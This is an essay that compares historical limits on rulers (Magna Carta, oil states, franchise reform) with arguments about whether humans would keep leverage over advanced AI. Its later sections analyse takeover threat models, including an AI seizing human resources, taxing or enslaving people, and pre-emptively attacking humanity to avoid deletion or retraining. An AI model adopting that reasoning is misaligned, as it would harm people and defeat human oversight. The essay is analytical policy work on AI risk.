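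The nobles held their land from the king and owed him attendance at his court, and absence marked a noble as a rebel. The king also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to commit the people at home. This mainly benefited him, because a community could not refuse to pay a tax after its representative had agreed to it. Communities also had to cover the cost of sending representatives, which for a knight could be twice his daily wage for military service. Being represented was a duty, like jury service today. People began to compete for seats only later, as Parliament gained influence.

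Boucoyannis also reinterprets Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced on King John in 1215 after he had lost a war in France. The charter followed almost two decades in which John had taken extraordinary sums from his subjects, though it looks like a bargain with a weak king. Only two of its 63 articles dealt with taxation, and later versions left them out. By 1400 Parliament had responded to demands for taxes by asking kings to reconfirm the charter forty times. Parliament would not have had to ask so often if a king's need for money had reliably restrained him.

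French assemblies often bargained harder. Some refused to pay for a war that had not yet begun, and some got their money back when an expected war never came. But their representatives could say they had no authority to commit anyone, and the nobles largely escaped taxation. France's national assembly did not meet between 1614 and 1789. In *Power over the most Powerful*, an essay on the University of Oxford's website, Boucoyannis puts English revenue per head at three to four times the French level between 1200 and 1498.

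Boucoyannis's argument is a serious objection to the idea that a needy ruler will simply trade rights for money, but a weaker one to the idea that need restrains rulers once their subjects can act together. English kings first responded to their need with compulsion, as Domar's landowners did. But they compelled the most powerful people in the country, who shared a grievance, to meet regularly in one place. This made it much easier for those people to refuse a tax together, and Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining mattered once Parliament was established. Fear also played a part, since nobles like those who rebelled against King John had armed men.

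Blanton and Fargher's figures partly support her. Across their 30 states, control over the ruler correlated with bureaucratization at 0.76, much more strongly than with the source of revenue, so capable governments tended to have limited rulers. But the correlation falls to 0.49 when calculated from the states' ranks, and the scores for control and bureaucratization measure partly similar things.

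A less powerful government may give way more easily to a particular group. In 1568 the Ottoman sultan Selim II was about to take the property of the monks of Mount Athos, but he backed down when they threatened to sell up and scatter around the world, which would have cost him their taxes. A few decades earlier, Henry VIII had seized the land of England's monasteries with Parliament's approval. An assembly can restrain a ruler in general and still let him rob a group that most of the assembly's members are willing to sacrifice.

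### Lords who stopped feeding their followers

Adam Smith's *How the Commerce of the Towns Contributed to the Improvement of the Country*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), is the classic account of what happens when the powerful no longer need their followers. Smith argues that before there was much trade, a great landowner had more food than his household could eat and nothing to exchange it for. He used the surplus to feed hundreds of retainers, who served and fought for him, and he let land to tenants for almost nothing. In the Scottish Highlands, a sheep or a lamb was a common rent for enough land to keep a family.

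A great lord's dependents had to obey him because they lived on what he gave them. One Highland gentleman, Cameron of Lochiel, never had more than £500 a year in rent but took 800 of his people into the rebellion of 1745. The king could not enforce a small debt on a great lord's land without something close to a civil war.

Then merchants began to sell luxuries, and landowners could spend their whole income on themselves. Smith says they spent what would have kept a thousand men for a year on something like a pair of diamond buckles. They dismissed their retainers, removed the tenants they didn't need and raised the rents of the rest. Tenants would pay more only if they were sure of staying long enough to profit from improving the land, so landowners granted long leases. A tenant with a long lease no longer had to obey his landlord. The landowners could no longer defy the courts, and Smith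 thought they had become as insignificant as any rich townsman.

This story can support either side. As soon as the lords found a better use for their money, they needed ordinary people less and stopped being generous to them, as the need view would predict, and some tenants lost their farms. But Smith thought the same change greatly improved public happiness, because it freed ordinary people from the lords' control.

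Both effects are possible because dependence ran in two directions. The retainers depended on one lord for everything they ate, so being dismissed could ruin them. But towns offered other work, and a craftsman with a hundred customers doesn't have to obey any of them. The lords gave up their power when they stopped caring about what the retainers supplied, which is Emerson's "withdrawal". Their diamond buckles could not replace the retainers as fighters. If they had replaced the retainers with foreign mercenaries, they would have kept their power and had much less reason to be generous.

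The Jews of medieval England fared far worse when the Crown lost interest in them. As Boucoyannis describes, their wealth in the 1240s was equal to a third of the coins in circulation. By 1258 the Crown had taxed away more than half of their capital. In 1290 Edward I asked Parliament for the largest tax of his reign, and Parliament demanded that he expel the Jews. He complied within months, although kings had been breaking their promises about Magna Carta for decades. By then, he had almost nothing to lose by expelling them. Hatred of Jews was also a cause, and other European rulers expelled them without a parliament asking. But the sequence suggests that the Crown's need for their money had protected them from expulsion while giving it a reason to plunder them.

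### Oil income as a substitute for taxes

Oil is the best modern example of a substitute for taxpayers, which is why some writers compare it with AI. Suppose a ruler needs 100 in revenue to pay his army and officials. If it all comes from taxes, a tax strike would topple him. If oil brings in 80, a strike costs him only the other 20, and he may prefer to keep taxes low and avoid a dispute with taxpayers.

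In his 2001 paper "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?", the political scientist Michael Ross concluded that it does. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, credits him with helping to popularize the idea of a "resource curse". The proposed mechanism is that oil gives the government a large income that doesn't come from taxes. The government uses this money to combine low taxes with high spending, which weakens demands for democracy. It also spends heavily on the armed forces, who stay loyal and silence opponents. An oil-rich ruler would therefore need soldiers more than taxpayers.

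Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such findings came mainly from comparing different countries over fairly short periods. Some lasting feature, such as a weak state, could make a country both authoritarian and dependent on oil. They therefore followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make a country less democratic.

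Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then most oil-exporting countries nationalized their industries, and the money went to their governments. If oil harms democracy by freeing rulers from taxpayers, it should have done so mainly after nationalization, and a study that treats two centuries alike could miss the effect. The reply is reasonable, though it narrows the original claim.

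Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, dealt with Haber and Menaldo's problem in another way. Oil can form only in certain kinds of rock basin, which a country's politics cannot change, so he used differences in these basins to estimate the effect of oil. He found that oil impedes democracy and the state's ability to collect taxes, but found no sign that it leads to more coup attempts or political purges.

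The most useful evidence on rulers' need for taxpayers comes from countries whose oil began to run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries where production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many other countries also became more democratic in those decades, so it is more informative to compare these countries with the general trend among oil producers. They followed that trend before the peak, but fifteen years after the peak they were about 9 points above the trend on a 100-point scale of democracy.

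The gain was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 points in those that peaked earlier, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The gain also seemed larger in countries with more oil, but that group had only six countries.

The order of events fits the proposed mechanism fairly well. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak. Pro-democracy protests and electoral competition increased over the next six or seven years. Violent repression stayed about the same for roughly a decade and then dropped sharply. But falling revenue makes a ruler need taxpayers more and also leaves him less money for soldiers, so he may be giving way partly out of fear. These countries also remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

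Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, call the debate over the resource curse unresolved and argue that most studies wrongly measure oil income without subtracting production costs. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that the curse exists but find substantial evidence that oil stabilizes authoritarian governments. The safest conclusion seems to be the narrower one, that oil probably helps rulers who are already free of voters stay that way. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker.

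### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway discovered a giant offshore oil field in 1969 and remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. The main reason is probably that democracy was established before the oil was found. Norwegian women had won the vote on the same terms as men in 1913, so by 1969 no government could stay in office without winning elections. Oil reduced the government's need for taxes, but politicians needed votes as much as before.

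Norway also kept much of the old relationship between the state and taxpayers. Norwegians still pay high taxes, and the state puts its oil income into an investment fund. Since 2001 a guideline has limited what governments take from the fund, on average, to roughly its expected return, so a minister who wants to spend more still has to ask taxpayers for the money.

Norway appears to fit a broader pattern. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared each of 12 countries with oil to a weighted mixture of countries that had a similar earlier history but no oil shock. Oil made most of the 12 less democratic in the long run, but not those that were already highly democratic.

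Guyana, a much poorer country where oil production began in 2019, is a harder test. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll argue that oil has not transformed its politics as the resource curse would suggest. They think Guyana's democracy is in danger, but they blame winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and politicians who are only weakly committed to democracy. It is still early to judge, since oil money can take many years to change a government.

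### Why elites gave poor men the vote

Between the early nineteenth century and the end of the First World War, elites in many Western countries gave the vote to people with little or no property. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that they did so because they feared revolution. The poor can threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during an economic crisis. The rich could promise them a larger share of the country's wealth, but the poor know that the rich may break that promise once the danger passes. The vote is harder to take back, so granting it makes the promise believable.

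Others argue that modern states widened voting rights because they wanted mass armies and more tax revenue, and people might fight and pay more willingly if they had a say in government. Swedish campaigners used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". Several countries, including Britain and Germany, widened voting rights in 1918, just after asking millions of men to fight. But revolution had broken out in Russia the year before, and returning soldiers knew how to use weapons, so fear of revolution could also explain the reforms.

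One way to separate the effects of fear and need is to look for events that frighten elites without changing how much they need anyone. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen did this in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) with revolutionary events in neighboring countries, which show that a revolution could happen at home but barely change a government's need for taxes. They found strong support for the fear explanation in European countries between 1820 and 1938, and some evidence that war also led to wider voting rights.

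A second test comes from England's Swing riots of 1830–31, in which farm workers destroyed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. They had little leverage left as workers because the machines could replace them, but they could still burn barns. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas close to riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote the following year, but mostly to middle-class men, and the rioters got nothing from the reform.

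When the tsar's government created local assemblies in Russia in 1864, it gave peasants fewer seats in districts where unrest had been more frequent, according to *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), by Paul Castañeda Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which peasants who can rebel at almost any time don't need a lasting guarantee, because the government has to keep them content anyway. It is the opposite of what we would expect if rulers simply gave more seats to the people they feared more.

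The idea that states widened the vote to raise taxes has less support. Boucoyannis cites research showing that governments introduced income taxes earlier where fewer people could vote, so they did not need to let the poor vote to get the tax. Overall, fear seems to explain the timing of these reforms better than need does, though the need for soldiers probably helped in wartime.

### How long restraint outlasts need

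Restraint tends to fade over years or decades. Countries whose oil production peaked after 1980 fell steadily behind countries without oil in the ten years before the peak. Smith also describes the dismissal of retainers as gradual. The king expelled England's Jews within months of deciding to, but this was more than thirty years after the Crown had taken most of their capital.

Voting rights have lasted much better. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Both countries still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, but these cases suggest that a right can outlast one of the reasons for granting it, particularly when the people who hold it can vote out anyone who tries to remove it.

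Early states had few elections, so limits on their rulers depended on other institutions, and Venice's were among the strongest. Its elected head of state, the doge, could not engage in trade, officials watched him, and a council could remove him for corruption or incompetence, and did so several times. Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Moral Collapse and State Failure* that this may partly explain why Venice kept its standards of government longer than Ming China, Mughal India or imperial Rome, which had no such procedure.

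Venice's procedure for removing a doge failed in the 1620s. The sons of the doge Giovanni Corner broke the rules on business and church appointments, and the Council of Ten did little about it. Many Venetians suspected that its members were corrupt or were protecting a man of their own class. The city's larger governing council then gave the Ten even more power. A procedure for removing a ruler works only if the people in charge of it are willing to use it, and in Venice they had come to have more in common with the doge than with the public.

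The rulers of these four states still relied largely on what their people paid, but they abused them anyway. The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb began to tax Hindus more heavily than Muslims and approved the destruction of new temples, although Hindus were a large part of the population that supported him. Revolts and a collapse in farm production followed. Across the 30 states, those with good government kept their main policies for 166 years on average, compared with 152 for the more authoritarian ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the well-governed states did collapse, they were more likely to suffer serious economic and population decline. Rulers who depend on their subjects are harmed by mistreating them, but the harm can come too late to change their minds.

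## The case that humans would keep leverage over advanced AI

An advanced AI might plan further ahead than any king. Several writers argue that even a misaligned AI would gain more by trading with people or taxing them than by robbing them. If these writers are right, people could keep some leverage over AI systems they could never defeat.

### Why an AI might buy what it could make better

The argument usually starts with comparative advantage, the idea that it can pay to buy something you could make better yourself, if making it would keep you from more valuable work. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein illustrate it with a tax lawyer named Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Preparing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost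 fees, so she hires Betty.

An AI can copy itself, so it would not run short of working hours as Alice does, but it could run short of computing power. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives this difference as the reason people would still have work to do. Suppose an hour on an AI's computers can produce either 100 machine designs or, by steering robots, 10 server repairs, and a person is worse at both.

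| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 designs |
| Person | 1 | 2 | Half a design |

In the time the AI takes to make one repair, it could produce 10 designs, while a person could produce only half a design in the time they take. Both sides therefore gain from trading at any rate between half a design and 10 designs per repair. At 4 designs per repair, the AI can trade 40 designs for 10 repairs and spend the hour it saves making 100 designs. It ends up with the same 10 repairs and 60 extra designs. The people spend five hours on the repairs and receive 40 designs, when they could have made only 5 themselves in that time.

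Progress in AI doesn't necessarily end this trade. If the AI learns to make 1,000 designs an hour but gets no better at repairs, each repair takes time in which it could have made 100 designs, so it can offer people ten times as much as before to do repairs. Salib and Goldstein conclude that bargains with humans could become more valuable as AI becomes more capable. They build on *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), an essay by the economist Noah Smith. Many readers took the essay as a promise that people would always have good jobs, but when Smith republished it two years later, he stressed that he had called this possible, not certain.

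This outcome is not guaranteed. If the AI instead becomes ten times better at repairs, it gives up only one design for each repair it makes, so a person who makes two repairs an hour can earn at most 2 designs an hour. That is still more than the single design he could make alone, so both sides gain from the trade. But if his food and housing cost the equivalent of 5 designs for each hour he works, he can't live on what he earns. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues more generally that people can keep a comparative advantage in something while most of them lose their jobs, wages collapse and the gains go to the owners of capital. Wages depend on whether AI improves faster at its own most valuable work than at the work people sell.

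### When people's land is worth more than their work

The example also assumes that the AI cannot take what people own. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the conditions it was built for, and secure property is probably the most important of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues against the idea that a powerful AI would leave people alone because the solar system has plenty for everyone. In a passage that *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* examines, he notes that the theory does not guarantee that horses would be spared the glue factory once cars arrived, or that Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

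In the first version of the example, a person's two repairs save the AI at most 20 designs an hour. If the land and electricity that keep him alive could run enough computers to make 30 designs an hour, the AI does better by taking them. It may take them even if it already has plenty. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that much to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't give even though he could easily afford it.

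Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They write that an AI short of energy would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, because it could do the work itself with less electricity than a person needs to live. They are more hopeful about an AI short of specialized chips, since people don't need those to survive. Such an AI could pay people in energy to work and save its chips for better uses.

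They add that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource. This is possible, but such an AI could probably build chip factories too, and every new chip would need electricity. The scarce resource could change several times, and people would be in danger whenever it was one they needed.

### Thompson's four cases

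In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks why an AI would pay for what it could steal, a question that comparative advantage leaves open. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. It might, for example, make paperclips and need zinc that people own. Thompson assumes that comparative advantage makes human output worth having, then weakens the humans' position step by step.

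At first, governments can still punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. If the AI expects to be punished for stealing the zinc, it will buy it instead. But people will punish the AI only if doing so would hurt them less than tolerating the theft, so they may let small thefts go. The AI holds back only because it fears punishment, and that fear ends when it becomes too strong for anyone to punish.

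Thompson next imagines several equally strong AIs, each controlling its own area, and people who can move their zinc production from one area to another. An AI that took everything would drive its producers away, so each AI may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Nambikwara families restrained their chiefs in much the same way. The protection depends on some rival taking less, and it fails if the AIs agree not to compete, as Estonian nobles did when they returned one another's runaways.

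In the third case, people have no other AI to turn to, because the AIs collude or one dominates. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure monopoly on theft benefits when his subjects produce more. If the AI takes everything this year, people will have little reason to mine zinc next year. It can instead take a yearly share that leaves them a reason to keep working, which Thompson calls a tax, though people get nothing in return.

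Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything now, s what it can take in each later year after doing so, and T the yearly tax. Its patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received a year from now. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by taxing if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Another way to write the same condition is

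δ(T − s)/(1 − δ) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI gets this year by seizing everything. The left-hand side is what it loses in all later years, when it receives s instead of T. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI gains an extra 60 this year by seizing everything but loses 30 in every later year. It therefore taxes rather than seizes if δ is at least 0.67.

| Yearly income after seizure (s) | Patience the AI needs to prefer taxing (δ) |
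|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

In Thompson's model, s is low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. But an AI that could work the mines with machines would have another source of income after seizing them. Once machines raise s to 40, the AI loses nothing by seizing everything, however patient it is. Thompson excludes this by assuming T is always larger than s. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But by his own formula, a patient AI will also seize everything if it has a good enough substitute for human work.

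Thompson expects an advanced AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can survive as copies. This is plausible if the AI's position is secure. But an AI that saw a 40% chance each year of losing control to a rival, or to people, would have a δ of at most 0.6, and would seize everything in the case shown in the first row of the table.

Patience can also work against people, because a patient AI has more reason to invest in replacing them. Suppose an AI could spend 100 now on machines that would bring in 60 a year from the mines, instead of the 40 a year it collects in tax. The extra 20 a year is worth about 40 today to an AI with a δ of 0.67, so it keeps the miners. The same gain is worth 180 to an AI with a δ of 0.9, so it buys the machines.

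Thompson also suggests that an AI monopolist might limit its own power. If it could commit to a fixed tax, a cap on its share or fair procedures for seizing property, people would invest more and it would have more to tax. Human rulers have sometimes done this for the same reason. But nobody could hold such an AI to its promise, and English kings kept breaking Magna Carta even though their barons had armies.

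### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is an AI that will get only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many others have competing claims, so it has no reason to preserve what people will produce later. Thompson adapts his answer from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People can produce just enough zinc for themselves, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay before they produce it.

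The AI will pay people in advance if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Suppose the trade is worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and it could earn 40 by doing something else without them. It pays in advance if a unit received on delivery is worth at least 0.8 to it today. Otherwise, it leaves people to live on the little they make. In the model, people keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise take what they have.

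This kind of withholding has an advantage over a strike because it doesn't require people to organize. Anyone who expects a thief to take his surplus has a reason not to produce one. Thompson presents the AI that comes once as the worst of the four cases for humanity, but by his own ranking people do as well from payment in advance as from ordinary trade, and better than under the monopolist's tax. This is because he lets people choose how much to produce only when the AI comes once. If they can withhold from that AI, it is hard to see why they couldn't also withhold from one that comes every year.

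The monopolist could force people to work, but an AI that can do that has no need to pay them in advance either. Withholding work also protects only what people have yet to make. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but it can take the mine, which matters a great deal if it has machines to work it.

### Slavery and an AI that needs nobody

Thompson treats the enslavement of people by an AI as a version of the monopolist case, in which the AI owns what people produce and pays them no market wage. A patient owner would still provide food, health care and education if these raised output enough to cover their cost. In his view, self-interest would therefore protect people against "gratuitous cruelty".

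This protection is weak because it covers only cruelty that doesn't benefit the stronger party. Russian and Estonian lords also needed their serfs alive and working, so they bound them to the land. On Thompson's reasoning, an AI would educate people only as far as their work required and have no reason to feed anyone too old or ill to work.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI, one that, together with its supporting industry, could survive and multiply even if every human died. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from people but might still harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. People could then pay it to pollute less, if both sides could cheaply agree on terms and enforce them. The greater the harm, he argues, the more reason people would have to find a way to pay.

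People may have a reason to bribe an AI but nothing to bribe it with. They could hardly bribe it with work it doesn't need, and if it wanted their land or minerals, it could take them. A bribe works only if people have something the AI values and cannot take by force, in which case it still has a use for them. An AI that doesn't need human help may also need a great deal of land and energy, so it isn't safe to assume that it would ignore what people own.

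### Rights that would let AIs trade

Thompson mostly asks what an AI would do once nobody could stop it. Salib and Goldstein want to establish trade earlier, with misaligned AIs of what they call moderate power. People could not reliably control these systems, but the systems would still risk a great deal in a war with humanity.

Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are property under current law. A company may delete or retrain one whose goals differ from its own, and the police and courts would side with the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to disempower people first, and people who see that have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the following payoffs, listing the AI's first.

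| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would survive to punish whoever broke it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a ban on deleting or mistreating AIs would be enough. Such protections burden people and bring little in return, so an AI would expect people to withdraw them eventually.

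They propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who wrongs them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and take the buyer to court if he refused to pay. In the model, each enforceable trade gives each side a payoff of 3. A successful surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000 but ends trade, which could otherwise continue indefinitely and would earn each side 5,001 after 1,667 trades.

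Even in the model, rights would not guarantee peace. Each side prefers to trade if it expects the other to trade, but prefers to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore rather grant the rights too early than too late. People who traded with AIs they could still exploit would give up some profit, which would be evidence that they meant to keep trading.

The figure of 1,667 trades depends on the model's odd assumption that an attacker's total is 5,000 however many trades came before, as if it lost everything it had earned from them. An AI that kept its earnings would care only about the trades still to come. Even after a million profitable trades, it would gain by a successful surprise attack if it expected fewer than 1,667 more. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides knew when people would stop being useful,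 each would have a reason to strike before the other did.

They also leave out impatience and suggest that including it would only increase the number of trades required. This is not always true. If each trade is worth 0.1% less today than the one before it, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and no number of trades will match the gain from attacking. The problem is smaller if people and AIs trade thousands of times a day, since the value of a trade then hardly falls from one to the next.

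Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The results are encouraging, but neither side in these conflicts could expect its power to multiply within a few years.

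In a separate paper on that difficulty, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that war is more likely when one side is growing stronger, because neither side can trust today's bargain to last. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. If the AI's chance of winning later rose to 90%, it could expect 72% and would no longer accept half. People who saw this coming might attack while they still had a chance. However, Goldstein mentions research suggesting that a rising power may be less eager to change the terms if it profits from trade.

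The right to own property could speed up this change, since an AI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI of moderate power would attack anyway if it had no rights, so granting it rights at worst delays the conflict. They admit the delay could make the conflict deadlier. They would therefore bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, require them to report how they use their computing power, and deny them any general right to privacy or to copy themselves. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking these rules.

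Some of Salib and Goldstein's other proposals rely on deterrence. One is a way to shut down dangerous AIs, which might make an attack too risky even if it worked only some of the time. Another is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs far more than it would hurt people. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that had nothing to gain from trade and could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing.

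### Working within human law

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also thinks AIs could gain by respecting human law, but he starts from a world with many AIs. He expects thousands of companies to combine human and AI workers and grow extremely fast. At first, people will own the computers, factories and capital these companies need, and will do physical work that is still difficult for the first human-level AIs. AI companies would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people than by trying to build a civilization of their own in the desert. Patel therefore thinks companies that stayed under human law would outcompete any that left it, as long as the law was not too burdensome.

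Patel compares humanity's position to that of retired people. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to support old people he has never met, because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse. He might well leave if the tax were 99%. Patel wants people to offer AIs terms they would rather accept than escape, and to honor their contracts with them. He thinks this is more realistic than hoping every future AI will love humanity enough to hand over all it produces.

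The comparison leaves out much of what protects retired people. They can vote, and most taxpayers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AIs would have no such reasons to support people, so their willingness to do so would depend much more on what they would lose by refusing.

Competition would also restrain a single company better than it would restrain many acting together. A single company that left would lose access to everyone else's factories and customers. But if most AI companies left at once, they could trade with one another, and the companies that stayed would be cut off from the best suppliers. Patel's argument holds only if AIs find it hard to agree on rules of their own or continue to need what people own.

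AIs' need for human factories is likely to be greatest at the beginning, because they could use leased factories to build their own. People therefore have good reason to settle the terms early, but Goldstein's warning about changing power also applies. An AI that is willing to pay a fifth of its income while it depends on human factories may refuse once it has replaced them.

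## The case that human leverage over AI runs out

An AI that pays to use human factories may stop paying once it has built its own. Pessimists expect people to lose their leverage in some such way, and some think it could happen without any AI turning against its makers. Companies and governments would keep replacing people wherever a machine was better or cheaper, until people had little left to withhold.

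### Institutions that run on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this argument. They call a large system, such as an economy or a government, "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their six claims are roughly these:

1. Such systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
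2. People keep them that way deliberately, for instance by voting, and also without meaning to, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both forms of control weaken.
4. Some systems already reward behavior that harms people, and AI may be better at earning those rewards.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in another worse.
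6. If they increasingly stop serving people, humanity will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and people may even struggle to survive.

The second claim matters most. Voting and boycotts are explicit control because people use them to get a particular result. People also exert control by participating in the economy, even when they aren't trying to influence anything. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and he can pay for it because he does work that others want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labor has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this kind of control because we have never seen an economy without it.

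Workers call a strike on purpose, but it succeeds only if their employer needs them. A vote doesn't depend on the voter being needed, since a retired person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. So how much leverage people would keep depends largely on whether votes would still constrain governments that no longer needed most voters for anything else.

Earlier machines also replaced workers, but they took over narrow tasks and left the thinking to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do the work and also decide what work to do. A company that kept people in charge would then lose business to faster rivals that didn't. Companies can also run as many copies of an AI as their computers can handle, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage.

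### How losses spread from one institution to another

In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but control less. Suppose people own half of an economy's wealth and AI systems that effectively own themselves hold the rest. If people's wealth grows by 5% a year and the AIs' by 20%, people will be 63% richer after ten years but will own only about a fifth of the total. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

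Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such an ideology alive by passing it among themselves. This is the most speculative part of their argument and probably the hardest to test.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

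These institutions may not reliably correct one another. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, a household that used to pay $10,000 a year in tax and now receives $30,000 would go from a source of revenue to an expense. It would depend more on a government that needed it less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's safety would then depend entirely on a government that has its own reasons to neglect them. AI companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

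The argument is strong on incentives but weaker on history. Early states that needed taxpayers tended to be better governed, but this need was only loosely linked to limits on the ruler, and fear of revolution explains the timing of many voting reforms better than need does. Being needed also did not protect slaves and serfs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which relied on people have committed terrible abuses, and claim only that such societies eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. That protection is much weaker than what most people have now, so losing it would not by itself explain why people would lose their other protections too.

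### AI income compared with oil income

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons, which are almost exactly need and fear. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears, and schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves.

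Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If governments came to rely on AI companies as heavily as these two countries rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Each country had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such differences to threats of revolt, which push rulers to build welfare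 states.

If that is right, fear can make a ruler generous even when he doesn't need his subjects' taxes. Drago and Laine don't expect this to help much with AI. A ruler who gives way under threat can go back on his promises later, and they think surveillance and cheap drones will make revolts easier to spot and defeat.

The comparison with oil has two weaknesses. The evidence on oil is disputed, and it mainly suggests that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power. Oil is profitable because its supply is limited, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model and enough chips can run it. If many companies sell similar models, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running them, and most of the gains would then go to customers. The comparison therefore works best if a few companies control AI, as Drago and Laine expect.

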